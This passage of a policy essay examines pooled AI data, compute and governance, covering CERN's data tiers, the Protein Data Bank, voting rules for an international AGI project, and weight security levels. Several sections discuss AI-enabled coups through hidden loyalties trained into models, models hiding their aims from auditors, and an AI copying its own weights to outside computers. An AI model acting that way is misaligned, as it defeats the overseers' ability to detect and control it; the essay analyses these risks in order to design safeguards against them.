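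Privacy is a separate problem. Removing names from medical records isn't enough to protect patients, because a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may together identify one person. The pool's operators can remove more detail, which makes the data less useful, or restrict who sees it.

Most pools will need several tiers of access, because some data is more sensitive or harder to use than the rest. CERN (2020) divides the data from its Large Hadron Collider into four levels. The first is published results, which are open to everyone, along with extra data that helps others reinterpret them. The second is simplified samples for teaching. The third is calibrated data that outsiders can use for research. CERN releases it with matching simulations, software and worked examples, and waives its rights in the data so that anyone may use it for any purpose. The fourth is the raw data. CERN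 doesn't release the full set, because it is too large and complicated for outsiders to use meaningfully. Even members of the experiments have no general direct access to it.

CERN's physicists also get to use the data first. The collaborations that run the experiments aim to start releasing research data within five years of the end of a run, and they may withhold it for longer if they are still working on it. This delay rewards the people who built the detectors. An AI pool might give companies that contribute data a similar period of exclusive use, though five years is a very long time in AI.

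Documentation and upkeep are easy to neglect because they cost money every year and produce nothing to announce. CERN warns outside users that they will lack the tacit knowledge its teams have built up over decades, and suggests that the teams offer these users some form of association. Users also need to know which version of a dataset they have, what its curators have corrected and whom to tell about an error.

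### Three kinds of access

Under open release, anyone can download and use the data. This is the simplest arrangement and the best for checking other people's work, but it is irreversible and gives careful and reckless developers the same access.

Under controlled research access, the pool's operators approve each user and project, and each user signs an agreement. The operators can refuse companies or admit only those that accept the pool's rules. But once a user has a copy of the data, the operators rely on audits and threats of legal action to enforce the agreement. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, let approved researchers download files for years but now has most of them work on its cloud platform.

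That platform is a secure environment, in which users run their programs on the pool's computers and take away only approved results. This works well for a study that produces a table of averages, but less well for training a model, because the user wants to take away the model's weights, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. The EU's data protection authorities advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

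A secure environment also means that users have to queue for compute again. The pool has to buy enough chips for their training runs and decide who goes first. But training on the pool's chips can help slow a race, because the pool's staff can see how much compute each member uses and stop a run that breaks the rules.

| Access | What the user takes away | What the pool can still do | Likely effect on a race |
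|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | A full copy | Publish corrections and new data | Removes exclusive advantages; helps newcomers |
| Controlled research access | A copy, under an agreement | Refuse new users; sue or exclude those who break the agreement | Depends on whether the agreement covers pace or safety |
| Secure environment | Approved results, perhaps including a model | Watch each run and stop it | Could enforce limits, if developers need the data badly enough |

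Competitors that won't hand over their data can still train a model together through federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central computer, which combines them. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies used this method in a project called MELLODDY to predict how molecules would behave, without having to show each other their chemical libraries. Federated learning suits companies that want a better shared tool, but it gives them no reason to stop building their own.

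### The Protein Data Bank

The best evidence of what open data can do for AI comes from biology. Proteins fold into complicated shapes that largely determine what they do, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. The Protein Data Bank, which collects the results, opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. American, European and Japanese centres and two specialised archives run it jointly under a charter.

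More than 60,000 scientists have contributed structures to the Protein Data Bank, and anyone may use them without restriction, as *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports. At least some scientists contributed because journals and funding agencies made depositing data a condition of publishing, as *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* explains. The same paper puts the archive's budget at about $5 million a year. Repeating all the experiments behind the structures would cost around $19 billion, by an estimate in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*.

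The same article says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would not have been possible without these structures to learn from. It says the same of RoseTTAFold, which academics led by a team at the University of Washington built at about the same time. A later version of DeepMind's program also learned from the archive. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* states that the team downloaded its copy on 12 January 2023 and that all the scientific datasets used in training the program are free to the public.

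Because everyone had the same structures, no developer could gain an advantage by owning them. Competition depended on algorithms, talent and compute, and DeepMind had plenty of all three. But the archive shortened its lead. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code. By the end of that year other groups, including one at MIT, had published programs of roughly similar accuracy, trained largely on the same public data. An open pool can make a lead less valuable, but it does so by keeping more competitors close behind the leader.

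DeepMind also shared its results. The public database of AlphaFold's predictions grew from about 300,000 in 2021 to more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, and other public archives have incorporated them. The Protein Data Bank's terms didn't oblige DeepMind to share them. If a pool doesn't require companies to share their results, they may not do so, especially if the results are worth more to them as secrets.

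The rule that filled the archive would also be hard to apply to AI developers. Academic biologists have to publish to get jobs and grants, so journals can require them to deposit their data, but companies that sell access to their models don't need to publish in journals. A government could instead require deposits from anyone who takes public research money or uses public chips, though most leading developers could avoid both.

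### What happened to the genes Celera held

The race to sequence the human genome provides an unusually good test of how restricting data affects later research. When Celera published its draft in 2001, it included some genes that the public Human Genome Project hadn't yet sequenced. Celera controlled these genes through contracts until the public project sequenced them too, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compares later work on these 1,682 genes with work on genes that had been public from the start.

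Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access to the database, and universities $7,500–15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew the data would soon be free, but they paid because they didn't want to wait.

Williams counted scientific papers linking each gene to a trait or disease and checked whether anyone offered a diagnostic test that used it. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, while other genes sequenced in the same year had 2.1. About 3 percent of Celera's genes appeared in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

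This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, which reduced the gap to roughly 20–30 percent. She also followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public.

Williams's third test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene didn't predict which year it was sequenced again. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon converged. But through 2009, scientists still knew less about what the genes in the 2003 group did, and Williams couldn't rule out that each extra year under Celera's control had caused the permanent loss of a year of research.

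Part of the cause may have been the timing of negotiations. Celera seems to have agreed most licences after a customer had made a discovery, when the customer had already spent its research money and was in a weak position to bargain. A company that foresees this may not start the research. A data pool could avoid the problem by publishing fixed terms in advance.

Celera's entry may have made the whole genome available sooner, so the study doesn't prove that the world would have been better off without the company. Williams suggests that rewarding Celera with a lump sum might have been better than giving it control over the data. For instance, a government could have bought out Celera's rights and made the genes public at once. A pool could do the same with a private dataset.

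This evidence strongly supports open data as a way to increase research, but it gives little support to the idea that open data slows a race, since more people worked on the public genes. For AI, the additional work might be on medicine or safety, but it might also be on more capable models. The result also suggests that a pool should be careful about giving its members periods of exclusive access. A year was enough to have a lasting effect on research on Celera's genes, and SEMATECH's members at first had exclusive access for a year to equipment that suppliers developed with its help.

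### Public data schemes and where they stand

The American research resource, NAIRR, already points its users to some public datasets. NSF's list includes images of shipwrecks and sea life, simulations of turbulence and a library of industry documents. Most would be useful to specialists but of little interest to a frontier developer. PatchDB, a collection of software security fixes, is closer to the work such developers do.

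NSF is putting more money into data, mostly to make existing collections easier to use. In July 2026 it announced $83 million for systems that connect data with computers and AI tools, including a National Data Platform led by the University of California, San Diego. The same month it invited proposals to improve scientific datasets. NJIT's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* gives the programme's budget as $60–100 million. Proposals were due on 4 November (NSF, *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)*, 2026), so any improved datasets are still some way off.

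A larger American pool depends on Congress. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent, would also give it curated datasets and an "AI data commons", according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Senators from both parties support the bill, but Congress hadn't passed it when FedScoop reported on it in 2026. One of its sponsors, Senator Todd Young, says the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China", so he evidently doesn't expect the data commons to slow AI developers down.

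The European Commission wants to attach data labs to its AI factories. The labs would help companies and researchers find data, clean it, remove personal details and combine it with data from others in the same industry. They could save small companies a lot of tedious work. They will do less to reduce the advantages companies get from exclusive data, because a company can choose not to share a valuable dataset.

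The European Health Data Space goes further, since it will require hospitals and other holders to make health data available for approved research. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but the rules on research use will apply to most kinds of data only from March 2029, and to some, such as genetic data, from 2031. Applicants will need a permit from a national body and will work in a secure environment. Permitted uses include training and testing AI, while the regulation bans others, such as advertising and decisions about someone's insurance. Patients will be able to opt out. Google and a university hospital will be able to apply under the same rules, so no developer should be able to get exclusive access to European health records through a private deal. However, the scheme is not yet operating, and the bodies that issue permits could make it slow.

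In June 2025 the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for training language models. They trained two fairly small models on it, which performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations. A newcomer can thus build a respectable model without buying licences or risking a lawsuit. But those Llama models date from 2023, and the leading developers can add the Common Pile to the data they already have.

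### CERN's data and Mistral's model

A public body can also work with a single company. On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French developer Mistral signed a statement of intent to build Flare, a model for analysing particle collisions. According to CNA, they will train it on billions of simulated collisions rather than on text, and it should replace some of the specialised programs physicists now use to identify particles. KultureGeek's *CERN et Mistral préparent Flare, une IA entraînée sur des collisions* explains that they begin with simulations because the physicists know which particles each one contains, so the model can learn from correct answers. The partners have announced no budget or timetable.

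Physicists would gain a tool they need to handle an accelerator upgrade, due around 2030, that CERN expects to produce ten times as many collisions. Mistral would gain experience with scientific data and a very good reference to show other customers. Collision data is unlikely to make a chatbot much better, but both partners say their models could later serve other sciences. Alliancy's *Le CERN et Mistral AI s’allient pour entraîner une IA* reports that CERN will contribute computing capacity, data and expertise, though the partners haven't said how they will divide the computing. CERN's member states would then be supporting one developer with both data and computing, the two resources that a public pool might share.

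The published accounts do not make clear whether Mistral's access is exclusive. CERN's head of information technology, Enrica Porcari, says the partnership will develop capabilities that can "serve the whole physics community and be shared". Alliancy reports that the partners still have to decide how to share the model, its weights and the research results. KultureGeek lists the licences and the available data among the open questions.

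CERN's own policies make permanent exclusivity unlikely. It has committed to releasing research data and matching simulations for anyone to use, including Mistral's rivals. In its AI strategy for 2026–2030, CERN favours open release of software and datasets, except for "critical assets and data", and promises balanced participation by industry. Mistral could still have a considerable advantage for some years, because the public releases come late and don't give rivals regular conversations with the people who built the detectors.

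That advantage matters little for a race to AGI as long as the data is about proton collisions. It would matter more if a health service made a similar agreement covering patient records, or if a government gave one developer the reports from its safety tests. CERN could set a useful precedent by offering the same simulations to any qualified developer at the same time, publishing Flare's weights, and keeping the right to maintain the model if Mistral loses interest. If Mistral objected that these terms left it too little to gain, CERN could pay it for the work, and the member states would at least know what the partnership cost them.

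## Keeping the institution's power in check

The managers of a pool would control chips, data or permission to train, and they could use that control for purposes other than slowing a race. They might favour a friendly company or refuse compute to a critic. In the worst case, they might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to take over a country.

### How a merger could end in a coup

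Forethought's objection to merging the Western developers rests on a series of steps. Suppose a government merges five frontier developers. The new project has the chips and staff of all five, and there are no longer four rivals with the expertise to notice misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. If each of the four had an independent 30 percent chance of finding something hidden in the fifth's models, at least one would find it 76 percent of the time. After the merger, nearly everyone with that expertise works for the people who hid it. (The figures are invented, and rivals usually see only the finished product, so the real loss may be smaller.)

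The merger also removes the pressure to sell. Competing developers offer good models early and cheaply because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best model to itself for much longer, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. It would probably also be closer to the government. A president who can't follow five companies closely can follow one project, choose its head and give it the state's money and intelligence.

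In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how someone in that position could seize power. Today, a coup needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or talk. Advanced AI could replace them in three ways:

- A leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only him.
- A developer could train a hidden loyalty into its AI, which would pass it on when it trained the next generation.
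- A few people could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy.

The plotters wouldn't have to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

If there were a single project, nobody outside it could reliably check its models for hidden loyalties, and the AI it used for its own checks might have the same loyalties. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so one flaw could affect all their systems. With several developers of similar ability, a government could have one developer's AI monitor another's.

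The likelihood of this scenario depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass top human experts at the relevant tasks, and most of their routes to a military coup also require armed forces to have replaced many soldiers with machines. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in April 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover. The first steps of the argument are much more certain than the last, because a merger removes competitors by definition, while a coup also requires someone who wants one and institutions that fail to stop it.

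### Ordinary abuses, and why the form matters

A shared facility poses little risk of a coup, because it trains no frontier model and its users can usually find chips elsewhere. But its managers can still abuse their control over who gets compute, as governments have done with research money. In April 2025, the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands on hiring and admissions. An administration could withhold time on a public cluster in the same way, and researchers who expected this might avoid politically sensitive subjects even without being threatened.

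Favouring allies is a similar problem in an international pool, where a powerful member might offer chip-hours in return for votes at the United Nations. Published criteria and outside reviewers make this harder. Publishing how many hours each applicant requested and received would also help, because favouritism is easier to see across many decisions than in a single one.

Military and surveillance uses are harder to rule out. A pool could copy CERN's ban on military work, but a model that finds diseased crops in drone footage can be adapted to find people. Surveillance can also be legal. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could check every tax return and permit of its opponents and ignore those of its allies.

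A shared laboratory may spread power more widely, as long as it doesn't become the leading developer. It would employ people who understand frontier models and don't work for AI companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats competition between open-source, public and private AI development as a check on power, and suggests adding independent oversight bodies that can compel people to give evidence. A laboratory run by the United States and China would be hard for one leader to capture, though the two governments could collude against everyone else.

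An exclusive project carries the greatest risk because it combines a lead in capability with a ban on rivals. Such a project is riskier if it is national than if it is multinational and every member has some real control.

### Are companies any safer?

Power over AI is already concentrated in private hands. According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, as of April 2025. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access to a company's best model, and once AI does most of the research, few employees might be left to object. At the time, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.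 It also protects some employees who report such dangers.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a stronger case for public control. It considers the possibility that AI improves itself so quickly that the first AGI project becomes, in effect, a world government. Whoever decides what the AI should do would then have enormous political power. Company boards and shareholder votes are designed for running businesses, and nobody has tested them on anything like this. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a tiny part of the public. Democratic government has at least some record of restraining people with political power.

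But the same note contains a good argument for leaving development to companies. A government has far more force than a company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. No one else in the country has that kind of power over a government's own project. This outside check seems to matter more for preventing a coup than whether the developer is legitimate, unless the government and the company are working together.

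Forethought proposes that several governments run the project, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can resist. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because of a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multinational project, the figure was much lower but still 31 percent.

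### When public bodies really are accountable

Harvard sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the freeze on its grants was illegal. The university knew what it had lost, could bring a case, and had the government's demands in writing. A researcher turned down by a public cluster would be in a roughly similar position if the cluster published its criteria and had to give reasons for its decisions.

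Auditors can also be effective. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how they could oversee a single AGI project run by the United States. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear complaints from staff. The defence secretary must send their reports to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined the crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines in 2021.

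Secrecy weakens these checks, because people can't challenge decisions they don't know about. Congress funded the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. Other scientists on the project petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but the petition had no effect.

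Secrecy also leaves staff unsure whether they may speak. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, since experts disagree so much about the risks. She would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely, and let dissenters put their case anonymously through a representative. She also doubts existing auditors have the technical knowledge to judge an AGI project's safety, and suggests a special inspector general with expert staff.

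Much of what outsiders need for oversight isn't sensitive. A project has to protect its model weights, but it can publish how much compute each department uses, how many people have access to its best model and what rules that model follows. Legislators from all the main parties could see the rest in private.

### A board that the president can dismiss

Hastings-Woodhouse would give most control over a US project to a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would authorise the board to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project, and steps that might be irreversible would require a supermajority. The board would judge only technical safety, so that it didn't become too powerful. She bases it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, at most three from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate must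 confirm them.

A Supreme Court decision has since greatly weakened this design. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that rule in 1935. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that the president may dismiss commissioners at will. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the decision also effectively ends the requirement that both parties have seats. Under what remains of the 1935 precedent, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the president's removal power may not extend to an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

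Under the ruling, if Congress creates a board that can stop a training run, that board almost certainly exercises executive power, so a president could dismiss the members who voted to stop it. A board that only gives advice might keep its protection from dismissal, but the president could ignore it. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring the legislature to approve both appointments and removals at the top of a centralised project. In the United States, the Senate can still refuse to confirm a replacement, but it probably can't block a dismissal. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continues, though only by five votes to four.

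A special inspector general might not last either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

American allies such as Japan may be a better check on an American project than an American board, because a president can't dismiss their governments.

### Who could outvote whom

How good a check they would be depends on the voting rules. In MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), votes are proportional to shares in the project. The United States would have 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy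 a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

In the first case, countries buy all 23 points and every share carries a vote. The table gives the results for several thresholds and leaves out the founders' separate test.

| Votes needed | What the United States needs to win | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Nothing; it wins alone | Nobody |
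| Two-thirds | 14.7 more points, for example all eight other founders | Opponents with more than 33.3 points, for example the eight founders and buyers with 18.4 |
| 75 | 23 more points, for example all the buyers | Opponents with more than 25 points, for example the eight founders and others with 10.1 |
| 86 | 34 more points | Opponents with more than 14 points, for example the eight founders alone |

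The other countries have 48 points in total, so they can never pass anything without the United States. At the two-thirds threshold, the eight founders can't block a decision alone. The buyers and the countries in good standing together have 33 points, a third of a point too few to block one.

The founders' test is therefore the main check on the United States. Six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four can stop it, even if they have only 7 or 8 points between them. To pass one, the United States needs the support of five of the other eight founders. If those eight have equal shares, the six countries in favor have 61.4 points and need 5.3 more from other members. MacAskill includes the founders' test in his summary but not in his draft treaty. Without it, the United States could join with a few rich countries that had bought 14.7 points and overrule all eight of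 its founding partners, even on changes to the treaty.

The United States' power also depends on which shares count toward the two-thirds threshold. Companies can buy shares but not votes, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10 points for countries in good standing may not carry votes unless those countries join. If only voting shares count, the total is 67 points on the first day, before anyone has bought any. The United States has 52 of them, or 78 percent, and can meet the threshold alone until other countries have bought more than 11 points. If companies buy 12 or more of the 23 points on offer, other countries will not be able to buy enough to change this.

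If the threshold instead counts all 100 points, including unsold ones, the first major decision needs the votes of the United States and every other founder, again assuming equal shares. This reading fits better with the summary's statement that the United States gets 52 percent of the votes. But the wording of one sentence in the treaty could determine whether every ally has a veto or none does.

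Raising the threshold protects the smaller members from new decisions, but it also makes it harder to stop what is already happening. Under the draft treaty, enforcing the treaty's rules is a major decision, so the United States could use its 52 points to block any action against itself. A better rule would make risky steps hard to approve and easy to stop. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and resuming the run needs a supermajority of the board.

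Forethought would fix each country's voting share in advance instead of adjusting it to population. Otherwise, a country might be able to outvote the others after AGI by increasing its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens.

Votes help only if the losing side accepts the result. MacAskill would therefore put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the founders, so that six of them had to agree before anyone could use the model. But the soldiers guarding a data centre in Texas could disconnect a foreign switch, and the weights have to be decrypted for the model to run. MacAskill also concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. In the version published in Forethought's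 newsletter, he adds a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. This would work best for chips located in the owner's country.

### Rules of use and outside audits

Developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. A pool could publish one too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it require the AI to obey the law, refuse to help anyone evade the project's security or insert a hidden loyalty, and never serve the interests of a party or an individual official. Staff would record how people used the AI and review the records.

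Rules trained into a model fail if someone has a copy that was never trained to follow them. Employees of AI companies often use versions with few restrictions, and the head of a project could ask for one. The project could avoid making such copies, or require several people to approve each use. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places, so that others could tell if anyone later changed the model.

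It can also be unclear what obeying the law requires of an AI. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and an AI that accepts the president's reading is no obstacle to him. If it defers to a committee instead, the committee could stage the coup. Davidson and colleagues don't have a neat solution, but they recommend testing models on a very large number of strange and controversial cases before relying on them.

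To find a hidden loyalty in a model, outside auditors need access to its internal workings, its training data and a full history of the code that produced it. They also need AI about as good as the project's own, or the project may be able to hide things faster than they can find them. After a merger, few qualified people would be left to hire. Hastings-Woodhouse names several independent research groups, including METR and Redwood Research, but they are small, and a project with a large budget could recruit their staff.

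One way to keep expertise outside the institution is to keep other developers close behind it. Forethought's paper on a single Western project suggests making a leading developer sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute also takes account of better algorithms.) If the leader's best model took the equivalent of 10^27 operations, rivals could buy one that took 10^26. The aim is to stop one developer from getting too far ahead, but the sales would also help auditors, since people outside would have studied a model similar to the one being audited. However, more people would have dangerous models, and more of them might start racing.

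### Limits on money and politics

Forethought also suggests restricting what a single project may do with its money, for example by barring it from making a profit, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. These limits would help stop an ambitious director from building support outside the project, but they would do little against a president who already controlled it, because he would already have political power.

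Profits that go to the government create a different danger, because a government that depends less on taxes has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Davidson and colleagues compare these profits to oil revenue. In MacAskill's plan, more than half of the project's profits would go to the United States. Congress could reduce the danger by paying that money directly to citizens, though a later Congress could end the payments.

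### Pooling only the first stage of training

Davidson has also proposed a single project that would do as little as possible. It would have a monopoly on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of general data. This stage has usually taken most of the compute. The project's only other work would be to test the model for catastrophic risks and carry out any later training that pre-training and testing required. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products from it and compete to sell them.

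This design would end the race among Western companies to pre-train the largest model. The public could choose between suppliers, and the project couldn't charge consumers monopoly prices or spend its profits on politics. It probably protects against ordinary abuses better than any other design for a single project.

The plan is less reassuring about the risk of a coup. The project may still train AI agents to help with its research, so it would keep the capability MacAskill considers most dangerous. A hidden loyalty in the original model might survive the companies' changes and end up in all their products. The project would also decide which companies got a licence, so a president could have one cut off for refusing a surveillance contract. To guard against this, the licensing terms should require the project to offer every qualified company the same model on the same day at the same price,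 and let a company go to court if it is refused.

Developers also now use much more compute than they once did on the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Companies that all start from the same model could race on these later stages instead. The project could take over large-scale reinforcement learning too, but that would leave the companies less to compete on and give the project more power.

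### Can rules replace rivals?

Forethought's most important objection applies to all of these safeguards. Competition forces developers to sell access to their models, whereas a single project would do so only because of a policy, which is easier to reverse. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had become immensely powerful, and hasn't seen a plan that comes close to answering this.

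They admit that they could be wrong about merging. Their judgement depends partly on how likely they think it is that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, which they put below 10 percent. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the original risk is 10 percent, the merger removes 2 points of risk and adds 3. If it is 30 percent, the merger removes 6 and still adds 3. Two people who agree on a merger's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to merge, because they estimate the original risk differently.

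The best reply to Forethought is that governments can eliminate rival developers as well as repeal rules. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might use the Defense Production Act, a law on military supplies, to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far. Rivals can also merge, collude or fall too far behind to check the leader's power. Keeping several developers therefore also depends partly on a policy that someone has to defend.

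Some rules are also much harder to revoke than others. A project's directors can drop a promise they made themselves more easily than they can cancel a contract that needs another party's consent, or overrule a foreign government that owns a third of the chips and keeps them in its own country. Davidson and colleagues add that many leaders would seize power only if they got an easy chance, so a safeguard that a determined plotter could remove may still prevent most attempts.

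This reply works only if the people who would lose out if a rule were broken can defend it. For MacAskill's project, the allies would need the founders' test in the treaty and working chips on their own soil before the first large training run. The Netherlands and Japan can insist on both while the United States still depends on them for chip-making equipment. If they wait until the project has built AGI, the United States may no longer need anything they can withhold.

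## Protecting the pool against theft and misuse

Auditors and voting rules restrain the people who run a pool, but they don't stop an outsider from copying its models or an approved user from training something dangerous on its chips. The outsider has to get past guards and passwords, whereas the approved user already has an account and may look like any other researcher.

Theft affects racing as well as safety. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) says that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone with a model's weights can run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. If China could copy an American project's model, the American lead would be worth much less, so Forethought expects better security to reduce racing somewhat. Theft would also undermine the bargain in which a leader shares knowledge in return for a laggard's restraint.

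### One rich target or several poorer ones

Merging AI companies into one project leaves less to defend. Five companies have five security systems, and a thief can choose the weakest. One project could spend more on security than any of the five, and would probably have the help of American intelligence agencies. But it would also hold everything worth stealing, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. A project much bigger than the five companies combined could also be harder to protect than they were, because it would have more employees a spy could recruit and more buildings to guard.

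Suppose each company has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 41 percent. If any of the five models would let a terrorist group do great harm, the merger helps as long as the merged project's own risk is below 41 percent. But a rival state may want only the leading company's model, which it has a 10 percent chance of getting. Against that thief, the merger helps only if the project's risk is below 10 percent. (The figures are invented, and one spy agency's successes wouldn't really be independent.)

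Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker groups from obtaining models than to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would try harder after a merger. It also sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, though it says it lacks expertise in this area. Security alone is therefore a weak argument for a merger.

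Companies could pool their defences instead. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second in importance, and joint public and private investment ranked sixth. Some of the authors work for a company that sells AI security services and could profit from their advice, but independent reviewers checked the paper with that in mind.

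### What level a frontier project needs

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
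| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | A few central copies of the weights; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

RAND leaves developers and governments to decide which level a model needs. A single project fairly clearly needs SL5 if a government has announced that the project will decide the balance of power, because rivals will then make stealing the model a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to protect against such an effort. A shared laboratory near the frontier should have at least SL4. A shared facility could probably manage with SL2 for most users and SL3 for anyone training a valuable model.

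In 2024, RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve. It expected some measures to take perhaps five years to develop, and SL5 as a whole to require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to make SL5 available to frontier companies by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker guesses that most frontier companies are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

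A government that merged its AI developers in 2027 would collect their secrets in one place before anyone knew how to protect them there. This supports Brundage's plan to put security first.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the size of a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes. If the hardware lets only 10 kilobytes a second leave the machine, copying one terabyte takes more than three years, but the same connection can carry about 1,700 words of the model's answers every second. That is enough for a laboratory's own staff but not for millions of customers. The limit is also unworkable for a shared facility whose users need to copy their own models out. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about this measure and about the higher levels generally. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable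 states.

High security would also change who could work at an international pool. Some of RAND's experts would limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. Belfield points out that staff at secure government sites often can't bring in their phones or use ordinary office software, and that some security rules might be unlawfully discriminatory if a company adopted them without a government mandate. The members of MacAskill's project would have to agree on whose security service cleared staff from nine countries. Putting half the data centres outside the United States, as the project plans, would protect the members from one another but give thieves more sites to attack. A laboratory run by the United States and China could at best keep out third parties, since two of the most capable states would already be inside.

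Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful AI might also copy its own weights to outside computers, even before its training is complete. She recommends that a project plan its response to weight theft in advance, because by the time it discovers a theft, it can't get the weights back.

### The supercomputer break-ins of May 2020

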